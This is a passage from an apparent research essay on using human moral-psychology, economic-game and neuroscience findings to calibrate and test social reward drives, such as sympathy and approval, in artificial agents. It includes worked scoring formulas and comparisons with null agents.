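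The largest dataset comes from a website about self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.6 million decisions from over two million people in 233 countries and territories. In each session, respondents saw 13 unavoidable accidents, each with two possible outcomes, and chose what the car should do. They most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Other things being equal, they were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones.

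The visitors chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries. They also had to pick one of the two outcomes. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray later let people choose to treat everyone equally, most did so for features such as gender and social status. An agent fitted to the original answers might learn to rank people by features that most respondents would rather ignore.

Questionnaires on moral values are more general. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Jesse Graham and colleagues published in 2011 using data from over 34,000 website volunteers, has 30 scored items. For half of them, people rate how relevant a consideration, such as someone's suffering, is to deciding what is right. For the other half, they rate how far they agree with general statements. A revised version from 2023 draws on data from 25 populations. Someone who scores high on care thinks compassion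 is important but may still walk past a person in distress.

### Paying to stop a stranger's pain

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave each of 20 participants in Cambridge £20 and introduced them to a stranger, who was secretly working for the experimenters. In each of 20 rounds, the participant could spend up to £1 to weaken an electric shock to the stranger, and spending the full £1 cancelled it. The participant then watched the stranger's hand on what looked like live video. At the end, a random draw multiplied the remaining money by a number between 1 and 10.

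Players kept £12.52 on average. Another 26 people, who only read a short description of the choice, kept an imaginary £1.53. The researchers had also surveyed 88 people, and 74% predicted the opposite, that people would keep less when the money and shocks were real.

The wording of the question may explain part of the gap. Readers had to say whether they would keep the £20 or spend it all to stop every shock, while real players could spend part of it. The published average and standard deviation (£5.43) exactly match what would result if 24 readers gave up everything and two kept everything. When 15 other people went through the full procedure with imaginary money and shocks, they kept about as much as the real players did. The groups were too small to rule out a difference of about £3, but the result suggests that a hypothetical choice can be a fair substitute for a real one if it has the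 same options and details.

Like the real players, the 15 people had also felt a sample shock. Real players rated its pain at 3.25 out of 10 on average, so people who only read about "painful" shocks may have imagined something worse.

The real players were also less selfish than the comparison suggests. If all the multipliers were equally likely, each pound was worth £5.50 on average. Players spent £7.48, so they gave up about £41 in expected winnings to spare a stranger some pain. A null agent would have kept all £20. The amount spent is therefore useful for setting a drive's strength, but it doesn't identify the drive. Players had met the stranger and knew that the experimenters would see their choices, so Approval Reward could have contributed. The amount players kept did not clearly correlate with feeling watched, but only 15 players answered that question.

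### One mouse or five

In the next experiment, people did more to reduce harm than others said they would. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) showed students at Ghent University two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. After 20 seconds, the five mice would apparently receive a very painful shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The machine never shocked any mice.

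Sixteen percent of the 192 students who faced the cages did not press the button, whereas 34% of the 83 who read a description said they would not. Students who faced the cages thought, on average, that there was a 55% chance the shocks were fake, though excluding the most sceptical did not change the results. The experimenter also stayed in the room, so some students may have pressed the button because they thought it would look better.

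All the students had also rated ten trolley-style dilemmas on a five-point scale. Each extra point in favour of sacrificing the few multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14 in the hypothetical version and by 1.35 in the real one. Only the hypothetical result was statistically significant. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that such dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour.

Evans and Brandt (2019), in *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*, tested whether the two associations differed and found no significant difference. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019), Bostyn and Roets accepted that they had too few participants for that comparison, but maintained that the real-life group was large enough to reveal a strong association. Their published figures imply a 95% interval from about 0.66 to 2.74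 for the real choices. This includes 2.14, so trolley answers might predict real choices as well as they predict hypothetical ones.

Students in the hypothetical group also answered the mouse question straight after the trolley questions, while the others waited one to two weeks. A wish to be consistent could therefore have strengthened the association in the hypothetical group. Colman, Gold and Pulford add in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that nobody asked the students whether pressing the button was morally permissible, and that permissibility is only one of the things people consider when they act.

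Students with more empathy for mice felt worse about the decision but were no more or less likely to press the button. Sympathy Reward predicts this. If each shocked mouse causes one unit of distress and the agent gives that distress a weight of w, pressing the button is worth

5w − w = 4w

This is positive for any w above zero, so a stronger drive makes the decision more unpleasant without changing it. A designer therefore can't use this choice to set the strength of Sympathy Reward. An agent that refuses to press needs another motive, such as an aversion to causing harm itself. If that aversion has strength h, the agent presses when 4w is greater than h, so the choice depends only on the ratio of w to h.

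Sympathy Reward alone also gives the same answer in the switch and footbridge versions, because the numbers of people saved and killed are the same. People judge the two versions differently, so reproducing that difference is a good test of whatever else the designer has added.

### Real shocks to people

In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues later ran the experiment with people, testing 794 participants in two studies. Each participant could let two people receive a painful but safe shock or direct it to a third person instead. Participants had answered hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier, and their answers moderately predicted what they did. In the essay *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". Either way, this is better evidence of a link than the mouse experiment gave. Bostyn's group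 also published a replication of the mouse experiment in 2025, which a designer should consult before using the original percentages.

Each participant watched the shocks and then faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain more evenly. Bostyn reports that a person's first choice did not help predict the second. This is compatible with two-thirds making the same choice twice, because if 79% of people choose to shock the single person each time and the two choices are unrelated, about a third of people will switch.

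The second choice is valuable for testing a drive specification because agents with different drives can make the same first choice. An agent that minimises the total number of shocks will shock the single person both times. Another agent might minimise total distress, where each person's distress is the square of the number of shocks they have received. It also shocks the single person first, because this causes 1 unit of distress, compared with 2 for shocking the pair. Shocking the same person again would bring the total to 4, while shocking the pair would bring it to 3, so this agent switches to the pair.

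People gave more varied reasons than philosophers' categories allow. Researchers usually label the choice to shock one person "utilitarian", because it aims at the least total harm, and the refusal "deontological", because it follows a rule against harming. Some participants did reason this way. Others let the pair be shocked because the two would have each other's company, or because they did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) criticises the habit of reading a theory of moral thinking into the two labels. An agent may press the button as often as people do without sharing any of their reasons.

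Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, used money instead of shocks. Participants made trolley-style choices about which other participants would lose $1 bonuses, and could not gain or lose anything themselves. The 301 participants had answered ordinary trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier. Those who had always chosen the smaller loss in the earlier dilemmas were about 13 percentage points more likely to choose it with real bonuses, after adjustment for age, sex and other characteristics. Four to five years is a long gap for a prediction, but losing a small bonus is a much milder harm than a shock.

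In the mouse experiment, measures of psychopathic traits and concern for others were related to the trolley answers but did not predict who pressed the button. Dickinson also found that the links between personality and hypothetical choices were largely absent when the choices had consequences. A simulated population that reproduces those links may therefore be matching how different people answer questionnaires rather than how they act.

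### Appearing fair and teaching ethics

In 1997, Daniel Batson and colleagues had people assign two tasks, one to themselves and one to another participant. One task offered a chance to win a prize and the other was dull. The researchers provided a coin and mentioned that most people thought tossing it was the fairest method. In one experiment, 10 of the 20 participants tossed the coin, and nine of those 10 gave themselves the better task. With a fair coin, at least nine of 10 tossers would win the better task in only about one in a hundred experiments.

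Ten people is a tiny sample, but Batson's group found the same pattern in several later experiments. When participants faced a mirror while deciding, those who tossed the coin got the better task only about half the time. Batson concluded that many people want to appear fair, even to themselves, without giving anything up to be fair.

An agent with Approval Reward could also learn to toss the coin for show if watchers approve of the toss but can't see the result. The designer can test for this by varying whether watchers can see the result. Sympathy Reward gives the agent no reason to toss the coin for show.

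Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust looked for a gap between what professional ethicists say and what they do. Their 2014 survey compared American ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other fields. On a scale from very morally bad to very morally good, 60% of the ethicists placed regularly eating the meat of mammals on the bad side, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of the remaining professors. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of the remaining professors. Across a range of behaviour, including voting and answering students' emails, ethicists acted no better than their colleagues.

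The ethicists thus held stricter standards than other people but behaved much the same. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study in 2019 with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and found mostly the same results. Vegetarianism was an exception, because the ethicists held stricter views on it and also reported eating less meat. Moral beliefs may therefore affect some kinds of behaviour and not others, so a designer can't use one standard correction to predict actions from judgments.

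### How judgments vary between societies

H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) told stories about wrongdoing to 322 people in eight small-scale societies, Los Angeles and a Ukrainian village. The stories varied in whether someone did harm on purpose or by accident. Intentions affected people's judgments to some degree everywhere, but far more in Los Angeles than on the Fijian island of Yasawa, where people judged some accidents almost as harshly as deliberate acts.

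Agents with the same Approval Reward could therefore behave differently in communities that blame accidents differently. Suppose an agent can take a shortcut that accidentally hurts someone one time in five, or a safer route that reduces its reward by 0.5. In one community, others' disapproval of an accident reduces the agent's reward by 1, so the shortcut reduces it by 0.2 on average and the agent takes it. In a community that blames accidents more heavily, disapproval reduces the reward by 4. The shortcut then reduces it by 0.8 on average, and the agent takes the safer route. An agent with only Sympathy Reward would be equally careful in both communities, because the injury hurts the victim just as much. These figures are invented, but a designer could compare the direction of the change with data on how careful people are in different societies.

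Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their respondents' answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and the Southern one consists mainly of Latin America and places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Respondents in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger preference for sparing women over men.

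Respondents in countries with weaker legal institutions were also more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and those in more unequal countries distinguished more sharply between high-status and low-status characters. Agents raised in different simulated communities should develop such differences on their own, as they should with offers in the economic games.

### What a language-trained agent can copy

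An agent can also learn people's standards by reading about them. Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, learned from 1.7 million human moral judgments and matched people's judgments on new examples over 90% of the time. In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, rate 464 moral scenarios and found a correlation of 0.95 between its ratings and the average human ratings. Neither system had anything like Sympathy Reward. But GPT-3.5 had been rewarded in training for answers people preferred, so a model trained only to predict text would make a cleaner null agent.

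Suppose three agents have all read that it is right to stop a stranger's shocks, and all find money rewarding. The table shows what they do if each drive is strong enough to outweigh the cost but imagined approval is not.

| Agent | Answers that stopping the shocks is right | Pays to stop them when watched | Pays when nobody will know |
|---|---|---|---|
| No social drive | Yes | No | No |
| Approval Reward | Yes | Yes | No |
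| Sympathy Reward | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The answers in the first column don't distinguish any of the agents. Even an agent that has never read a moral judgment could learn to give the right answers if its training rewarded them.

Judgments are more useful for testing how an agent evaluates others. Few people ever face a real trolley dilemma, but everyone judges what other people do, and Bostyn and Roets agree that hypothetical dilemmas can help explain those judgments. A designer can let an agent watch one stranger cause harm deliberately and another cause the same harm by accident, then see which it prefers as a partner. The deliberate harmer should be the more useful partner, so that the agent loses something by avoiding it and its choice is more than a verbal answer. Neither stranger should be able to harm the agent, because a null agent may also avoid the deliberate harmer to protect itself.

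Designers can also use people's moral judgments to test what an agent expects others to approve of. Approval Reward can't guide behaviour properly if the agent has learned the wrong standards. Before blaming the drive for a failure, a designer should check that the agent can predict which acts its community will praise. An agent that passes knows the standards but may not find approval rewarding.

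### Choosing between judgments and behaviour

Behaviour is the better target for a scientist who wants to explain people, because it shows how a drive competes with other motives. A model that gives up all £20 to stop the shocks matches what most readers said but not what any real player did.

An engineer has more reason to use judgments. People often approve of better conduct than their own, and an engineer wouldn't want an artificial agent to copy Batson's coin-tossers just because people behave that way. Researchers can also ask for judgments about situations they can't ethically create.

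But what people say is not always a better standard than what they do. The students in front of the cages were more willing to reduce the total harm than the students who only read about the cages. Whether that makes them better depends on whether one thinks it is right to cause harm to prevent more of it. Popular preferences can also conflict with principles that a society has good reason to keep. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving proposed prohibiting distinctions based on age, although sparing the young is one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data.

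An engineer therefore has to decide which judgments should become requirements, then test whether the agent meets them when doing so means giving something up. If the agent is required to stop the shocks to the stranger, the test should make it give up real reward to do so, including when it expects nobody to find out.

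## Brain activity as a target for an agent's internal signals

An agent that pays to stop a stranger's shocks when nobody will find out must have some motive besides other people's approval, but the payment doesn't show what that motive is. A designer can find out by inspecting the agent's reward. We can't inspect a person's reward directly, but brain recordings give some indirect evidence of it. A drive specification defines what reward should follow each event, so it also implies how certain brain signals should rise and fall.

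### Agents that act alike

In the ultimatum game, responders who dislike getting less than others can refuse the same offers as responders who are hostile towards a stingy proposer. The table shows what accepting an offer is worth to each type of responder, as a share of the money being split, when both types refuse anything below 25%.

| Offer | Dislike of being behind | Hostility, if the proposer chose the offer | Hostility, if a lottery chose it |
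|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| 20% | −0.10 | −0.07 | 0.20 |
| 10% | −0.30 | −0.20 | 0.10 |

An experiment that can't distinguish two drives by behaviour may not distinguish them by brain activity either. When the proposer chooses, every value for the first responder is 1.5 times the value for the second. Nobody knows how much brain activity corresponds to one unit of reward, so researchers can compare only the signals' patterns, which are the same here. Without the lottery trials, even a perfect recording could not separate the two drives.

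### From an agent's reward to a brain recording

Most human studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of nerve cells. The blood response peaks about five seconds after the event that triggers it. Comparing an agent with a person takes four steps.

1. Give the agent the same trials that the person had, in the same order, and record its reward rₖ on each trial k.
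2. Spread each reward over time to imitate the slow blood response h. If trial k happened at time tₖ, the predicted signal is x(t) = Σ rₖ × h(t − tₖ).
3. Fit the recording from each part of the brain with signal(t) = b₀ + b₁ × x(t) + b₂ × z(t) + noise, where z is something else that might explain the signal, such as the money offered. A predictor like x or z is called a *regressor*.
4. Test whether b₁ differs from zero across people, and whether x predicts new recordings better than the same signal from a null agent does.

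The researcher must also decide which of the agent's signals to use. Many learning agents calculate a *prediction error*, the difference between the reward they get and the reward they expected. Suppose a responder expects $5 out of $10, gets $2 five times in a row, and moves its expectation 30% of the way towards each new offer. Its prediction errors are −3, −2.1, −1.5, −1.0 and −0.7. Every offer is equally unfair, so a signal that shrinks like this reflects surprise, while one that stays constant could reflect the drive's own reward.

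*Effects of Direct Social Experience on Trust Decisions and Neural Reward Circuitry* applies this method to trust. Prediction errors from a learning model matched activity in several regions, including the ventral striatum, an area deep in the brain that responds to many kinds of reward. *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning* compares the error signals of different learning algorithms in 39 people and finds evidence for more than one of them. A designer could compare simulated drives the same way.

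### Responses to unfair offers

In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, Sanfey (2003) scanned 19 responders, who had each met ten supposed proposers beforehand. Each responder played ten rounds with these people, ten with a computer and ten in which they simply received money. The researchers had fixed the offers in advance, half at $5 out of $10 and the rest between $1 and $3.

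Unfair offers from people activated the *anterior insula* and two frontal regions more than fair offers did. The anterior insula is a region of cortex that also responds to pain, hunger and disgust. It responded more to offers of $1 than to offers of $2, and more to unfair offers from people than to the same offers from a computer. Participants with a stronger response in the right insula accepted fewer unfair offers, a correlation of −0.45. With 19 participants, the 95% interval runs from about −0.75 to zero, so the link could be strong or negligible.

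The average response has replicated well. *Testosterone Administration Related Differences in Brain Activation during the Ultimatum Game* reports it in 68 people, and *Neural signatures of fairness-related normative decision making in the ultimatum game* (2015) finds it across earlier experiments. *Brain responses to self- and other- unfairness under resource distribution context* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies of unfairness to oneself and to others. Both kinds of unfairness activated the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate, a frontal region associated with conflict between possible actions, but unfairness to oneself activated them more strongly.

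The meaning of the response is less clear. In an *impunity game*, a responder who refuses an offer loses their own share but the proposer keeps theirs. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* reports that people refused unfair offers less often in this game than in the ultimatum game, but the insula and cingulate responded to unfair offers in both, so the response is not just a desire to punish. Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, measured brain waves and facial muscle activity in the same two games and concluded that preferences about outcomes explain refusals better than anger does.

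A strong brain response to inequality can even go with more acceptance of unfair offers. Numano, Frith and Haruno (2026), in *The human dorsal anterior cingulate facilitates acceptance of unfair offers*, scanned 63 responders and estimated from their choices and response times how much each disliked getting less than the other person. People whose choices showed less dislike tended to have a stronger cingulate response to inequality, with a correlation of −0.55. Numano and colleagues think this activity helps people overrule their aversion. They found the region by searching for this relationship, so the correlation is probably exaggerated. But if they are right, a designer who treated the cingulate response as the drive's reward would assign the strongest aversion to the people who accept the most unfair offers.

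Learning could also explain much of the insula's response. In *Computational Substrates of Norms and Their Violations during Social Exchange*, Xiang, Lohrenz and Montague accustomed some responders to high offers and others to low ones, then gave both groups the same medium offers. Activity in the insula and striatum followed the difference between an offer and what the responder had learned to expect. In Sanfey's experiment, offers from people averaged $3.40, so every unfair offer was also below average. A null agent that had learned to expect $3.40 would have a negative prediction error on exactly those trials.

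### Responses to other people's gains and approval

Sympathy Reward predicts that people find another's gain rewarding even if they did nothing to cause it. In 2007, William Harbaugh, Ulrich Mayr and Daniel Burghart gave 19 women $100 each and scanned them while money went from their accounts to a food bank. Some transfers were voluntary and others were compulsory, like a tax. The ventral striatum responded to the food bank's gains even when the transfer was compulsory, though more when it was voluntary. Women whose reward areas responded more to the food bank's gains than to their own gave more often.

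The compulsory transfers are useful because nobody earns credit for paying a tax, so Approval Reward can contribute little to the response. The larger response to voluntary gifts could come from real or imagined approval, but people also choose to give when they most want to, which would produce the same difference.

In 2010, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues tested how the brain responds to inequality, using 20 pairs of men. Both men in each pair received $30, and a random draw gave one of them another $50. During a brain scan, they considered further payments to themselves and to each other. The ventral striatum of the poorer men responded more to their own gains, while that of the richer men responded more to their partner's.

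In Fehr and Schmidt's model, someone who is ahead values a dollar for himself at 1 − b and a dollar for the other person at b. The richer men's response therefore requires b to exceed 0.5, well above the average of 0.331 that Nunnari and Pozzi estimated from choices. Sympathy Reward can explain the response without any dislike of inequality, if money matters less to people who have more. Suppose an extra dollar is worth 1/80 to the man with $80 and 1/30 to the man with $30. With a sympathy weight of w, the richer man values his partner's extra dollar at w/30, which is more than the value of his own if w is above 0.375. To separate the two explanations, the experimenters would need to make some pairs equally rich and others equally poor.

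The best-known evidence on approval comes from Keise Izuma and colleagues. In 2008, they scanned 19 people who won money in one session and read strangers' favourable impressions of them in another. Both the money and the praise activated the striatum. In 2010, they had people decide whether to donate to charity, either alone or in front of observers. Striatal activity before a donation was higher when others were watching, as Approval Reward predicts. However, a null agent that expects repayment could show the same difference, just as it could reproduce the effect of observers on giving.

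### What researchers mean by social reward

Studies of "social reward" don't all measure the same thing. *Defining Social Reward*, by Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues, reviews 384 experiments published up to May 2022 whose authors used the term.

| | Human studies | Animal studies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of studies | 276 | 108 |
| Reward involves two-way interaction | 17% | 82% |
| Another individual is physically present | 15% | 95% |
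| Median length of the reward | About 2 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Brain activity measured as the reward arrives | 44% | 13% |

In the human studies, the most common rewards were feedback on performance (51% of studies), faces (49%) and smiles (39%), usually shown as pictures on a screen. Only 3% treated giving as the reward. These studies therefore provide more evidence about receiving approval than about sympathy, though the "approval" may be a photograph of a smiling stranger who doesn't know the participant. Approval Reward predicts little response to such a photograph unless the participant believes that someone is really reacting to them. Stijovic and colleagues cite evidence that reward areas respond more when people believe their partner is a real person rather than a computer.

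A meta-analysis that pools all these tasks would give a designer a poor target. A designer would do better to use the few experiments in which what happens to the participant matches the trigger in the drive specification.

### What activity in a region can show

Suppose the insula responds in 80% of experiments that provoke an aversion to unfairness and in 40% of those that don't, and we initially put the probability of an aversion at 50%. Seeing the insula respond raises that probability only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%, because the insula also responds to many other things.

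Bartra, McGuire and Kable pooled 206 studies of how the brain represents value and found that activity in the anterior insula increased with good outcomes in some studies and with bad ones in others. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does unfairness evoke anger or disgust?*, used data from 3,266 people and found that unfairness shared insula activity with both anger and disgust. An insula response therefore cannot show which of these emotions a responder feels, let alone which drive produced it.

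Individual scans are also unreliable. In 2020, Maxwell Elliott and colleagues pooled 90 experiments in which 1,008 people had done the same task in the scanner more than once. The average reliability was 0.40, where 1 would mean perfect agreement between scans. Even a perfect measure of a person's drive would therefore be expected to correlate with one scan at only √0.40, or 0.63. This doesn't undermine the average response to unfair offers. A task can produce such similar responses in nearly everyone that the average is dependable but the differences between people are too small to reveal much.

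The result can also depend on how the scans are analysed. In another 2020 study, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making gambles and asked them to test the same nine hypotheses. No two teams analysed the data in the same way, and on average 20% disagreed with the majority about whether a hypothesis was supported. A designer who can also adjust the agent has even more ways to find a match by chance, so the designer needs to fix the region, the regressor and the analysis before comparing the agent with the scans.

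### Signals below the cortex

Byrnes places the innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and learning in the cortex and striatum. The well-known brain responses to unfairness and approval come from the cortex and striatum, so they may show what people have learned from their drives instead of the drives themselves.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes the signals that a researcher would ideally record. The first switches on when a person thinks of another person. The brain then briefly treats learned circuits that normally track the person's own feelings as tracking the other's, which gives a second signal for whether the other seems pleased or displeased. A third signal reflects whether the person regards the other as a friend or an enemy. Bodily arousal scales the resulting reward, so a boss's displeasure hurts more than a neighbour's. The sequence lasts a fraction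 of a second.

Standard fMRI can hardly detect whether a brain is signalling "friend" or "enemy". It averages activity over cubes two or three millimetres wide, which in the cortex can hold hundreds of thousands of nerve cells, while Byrnes notes that the brainstem's main centre for arousal contains only about 30,000. He also expects neighbouring groups of cells that suppress each other to produce the two signals. If both groups lie within one cube, a change from "friend" to "enemy" might leave the cube's average activity almost unchanged.

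Special methods help somewhat. Limbrick-Oldfield, Leech and colleagues (2018), in *Financial gain- and loss-related BOLD signals in the human ventral tegmental area*, used high-resolution imaging and corrected for the effects of heartbeat and breathing. The midbrain's dopamine areas responded, but to losses as well as gains. *Human substantia nigra and ventral tegmental area involvement* describes similar imaging, timed to the heartbeat, during the ultimatum game.

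Surgery allows more direct measurement. In *Dopamine and serotonin in human substantia nigra track social context*, Batten, Bang and colleagues (2024) measured both chemicals ten times a second in four patients with Parkinson's disease who played the ultimatum game during awake brain surgery. The patients accepted 50% of offers presented as coming from people and 75% of offers from a computer. Overall dopamine was higher when the offers supposedly came from people. Within a second of each offer, dopamine rose if the offer was better than the previous one and fell if it was worse, regardless of who made it, while serotonin followed the size of the current offer.

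The dopamine changes fit an ordinary prediction error about money, which a null agent would also have. The higher dopamine level with human partners is more relevant to social drives, but it could reflect attention or excitement as easily as reward. The sample was also only four patients with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine cells.

Davis, Perl and colleagues (2026), in *Single neurons in the human substantia nigra encode social learning signals*, recorded individual cells in the same region. Cells that probably release dopamine responded differently to offers above and below the expected norm, and the difference was larger with human partners. This is better evidence of a social signal, but the signal is still learned, because the person must first learn the norm.

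### Rodent circuits

In rodents, researchers can switch chosen cells on or off and see whether behaviour changes, which shows cause and effect much better than a scan does. *The neuroscience of unmet social needs* (Tomova, Tye and Saxe, 2019) describes a group of dopamine cells in the brainstem that make mice seek company after a day alone. Activating these cells made mice more sociable, and silencing them made isolated mice less sociable. Other circuits seem to make company pleasant once the mouse has it.

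In 2025, Ding Liu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues identified two connected groups of cells in the mouse hypothalamus. One becomes active during isolation and drives the mouse to seek company. The other becomes active on reunion and signals that the mouse has had enough. Seeing or smelling another mouse did not satisfy the need for company without touch.

These findings are nearly enough to specify a drive. Suppose that an agent's need for company rises by 0.1 for every hour alone, that ten minutes of contact halves it, and that the reward is the fall in need. After five hours alone, the first ten minutes of contact give a reward of 0.25 and the next ten give 0.125. After one hour alone, the first ten minutes give 0.05. The agent should seek more contact after longer isolation and gradually lose interest during contact, as mice do. This drive is neither Sympathy Reward nor Approval Reward,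 since it works even if the agent doesn't care what its companion feels.

In another 2025 study, Wenjian Sun, Li Zhang and colleagues put mice with unconscious companions. The mice sniffed and groomed their companions, then bit their mouths and pulled their tongues, which opened the airway and helped the companions recover sooner. They did this more for familiar companions and stopped once the companion moved. The behaviour depended on hypothalamus cells that release oxytocin, the hormone from the trust experiments.

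The help that mice give an unconscious companion looks like sympathy, but the companion shows neither pleasure nor distress, so a Sympathy Reward that depends on visible feelings would give an agent no reason to help it. The mice may have a separate drive that responds to stillness, or may want their companion's company back. Experiments in which rats free trapped companions raise similar doubts. Byrnes accepts that rats help selectively, but points out that a rat might find another's happy squeaks rewarding without representing what the other rat feels.

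Applying any of this to people is the greater difficulty. Tomova and colleagues note that human studies mostly examine rejection, which activates the insula and cingulate, while rodent studies examine isolation, which is a different experience. Tomova's group partly addressed this difference in 2020 by scanning 40 people after ten hours alone and after ten hours without food. The midbrain responded to pictures of social activities after isolation much as it did to pictures of food after fasting. People may therefore share something like the rodents' need for company. No comparable evidence links a particular group of human hypothalamus cells to sympathy or the wish for approval.

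### Comparisons worth making now

The safest comparisons concern the direction of an average response, in experiments where the drives disagree.

| Event | Response in human reward areas | Sympathy Reward | Approval Reward | Null agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A charity gains through a compulsory transfer | Increases | Reward | No reward | No reward |
| A person donates in front of observers instead of alone | Higher with observers | No difference | More reward with observers | No difference, unless praise has brought benefits |
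| A poorer partner gains | Higher than for one's own gain | Higher only if money matters more to the poor | No reward | No reward |

For each row, the designer should record the drive's reward, the agent's learned expectation and its prediction error separately. Activity in the striatum is more likely to match the expectation or the error than the reward. If it matches only the reward, that would be hard to reconcile with Byrnes's account of where the drives are in the brain.

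To test a fairness drive, a designer can give several agents the sequence of offers from an experiment like Xiang's, in which people's expectations change but the offers stay the same. The designer then checks whether the fairness drive explains any insula activity that a null agent's prediction errors don't. In *Great expectations*, Chang and Sanfey published brain maps of responses to unexpected offers. A designer can use these maps to choose a region in advance, but needs the original recordings to test an agent trial by trial.

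Brain scans are not yet reliable enough to use one person's scan to set the strength of one agent's drive. The mouse data on isolation are more promising for setting how a need for company grows and fades, if the designer then checks the result against people who have spent different lengths of time alone.

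## Combining the datasets into one set of tests

No single human finding can establish that an agent's Sympathy Reward works like the human drive. People give in dictator games partly for approval, toddlers may return crayons because they enjoy joining in, and the evidence on how the brain responds to a charity's gains comes from 19 women. An agent is less likely to match several findings by accident, as long as the designer chooses the findings and decides what counts as a match before running any agent.

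### Choosing findings and giving each a role

People have many motives, so we should not expect an agent with only Sympathy Reward to match them. It is fairer to give Approval Reward to both the agent under test and the null agent, so that they differ only in Sympathy Reward. Giving fell by about half when Hoffman made dictators anonymous, so the designer can set Approval Reward to account for about half of the usual gift and then keep it fixed.

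Each finding gets one of three roles. The designer uses some findings as tuning data to set the strength of Sympathy Reward, and others as held-out tests to check the result. The rest are worth reporting but should not count for or against the agent, because they are unreliable or because the null agent would match them too.

| Finding | Target | Role | Could the null agent match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
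| Gifts in ordinary dictator games | 28% on average; 36% of dictators give nothing | Tuning | About half the average gift |
| Toddlers help an adult who doesn't know anything is wrong | Help continues | Held-out test | Unlikely |
| A charity gains through a compulsory transfer | Reward rises | Held-out test | Unlikely |
| Lost wallets with and without a key | Reporting about 9 points higher with a key | Held-out test | Possibly, by seeking thanks |
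| Dictators can avoid learning what the recipient gets | Generous choices about 16 points less common | Held-out test | Possibly, since ignorance is an excuse |
| Infants choose between a Helper and a Hinderer | No preference in the largest study | Reported without scoring | Yes |
| Moral judgments | Agreement that it is right to stop a stranger's pain | Reported without scoring | Yes |

The held-out tests cover children and adults, effort and money, and behaviour and internal signals, so a single quirk of method is unlikely to explain success on all of them. The designer should also state in advance that any test the null agent passes will not count.

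### Setting tolerances

Human studies disagree with one another, so an agent can differ from the human average and still behave like people. A useful score divides the gap by the combined uncertainty:

score = (agent average − human average) / √(s²(human) + s²(agent) + τ²)

Here s(human) is the standard error of the human average, and s(agent) is the standard error of the agent's average over repeated training runs. The last term, τ (tau), is the standard deviation of the true averages across human studies, which many meta-analyses report. A score between −2 and 2 counts as a match.

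The average gift in Engel's meta-analysis, for example, is 28%. Individual gifts have a standard deviation of about 25 points, so the standard error for a pool of 10,000 dictators is 25/√10,000, or 0.25 points. We can estimate τ roughly from the 15 populations in Henrich's second round, whose average gifts ranged from 26% to 47%. The range of 15 normally distributed values is typically about 3.5 standard deviations, so τ is about 6 points.

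The agent's results are invented. Suppose that its average gift over ten training runs is 23%, and that the runs have a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error is 3/√10, or 0.95. A designer who ignored the variation between studies would calculate

(23 − 28) / √(0.25² + 0.95²) = −5.1

and reject the agent. With τ included, the score is

(23 − 28) / √(0.25² + 0.95² + 6²) = −0.8

and the agent passes. The stricter calculation would also reject many groups of people, because it requires the agent to match Engel's particular mix of studies far more closely than most human populations would. Further tuning to close the 5-point gap would fit the agent to that mix.

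The wider tolerance still excludes some bad agents. If the null agent gives 14% and varies as much between runs, it scores −2.3 and narrowly fails. An agent that always gives 50% scores about 3.7.

Sometimes the tolerance is so wide that the test is useless. Margoni and Surian's adjusted estimate for infants was 64%, based on 61 results, with an interval from 60% to 69%, which implies a standard error of 2.3 points. If all the results counted equally, a single result would have a standard deviation of about 2.3 × √61, or 18 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 12 points in a group of 16 infants, which leaves a τ of about √(18² − 12²), or 13 points. A null agent that chooses the Helper half the time would then score about −1 and pass. A designer can do this calculation before building anything, and the result is another reason not to score the infant data.

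The same formula works for a difference between two conditions, such as wallets with and without a key, or for the change in behaviour between two environments. The designer can use the earth mover's distance instead for a whole distribution of gifts.

With a limit of 2, even a perfect agent fails each test a little under 5% of the time, so it fails at least one of four independent tests about 17% of the time. Raising the limit to 3 cuts this to about 1%, but the null agent in the example would then pass.

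### How well people predict other people

Splitting a human sample into random halves, as with the contribution tables in public goods games, also sets a limit on how well any agent can predict people. If one half predicts the other half's results with an average error of 5 points, an agent with an error of 6 is doing almost as well as possible. An error of 2 would be suspicious, because the agent may have been fitted to the noise in that sample.

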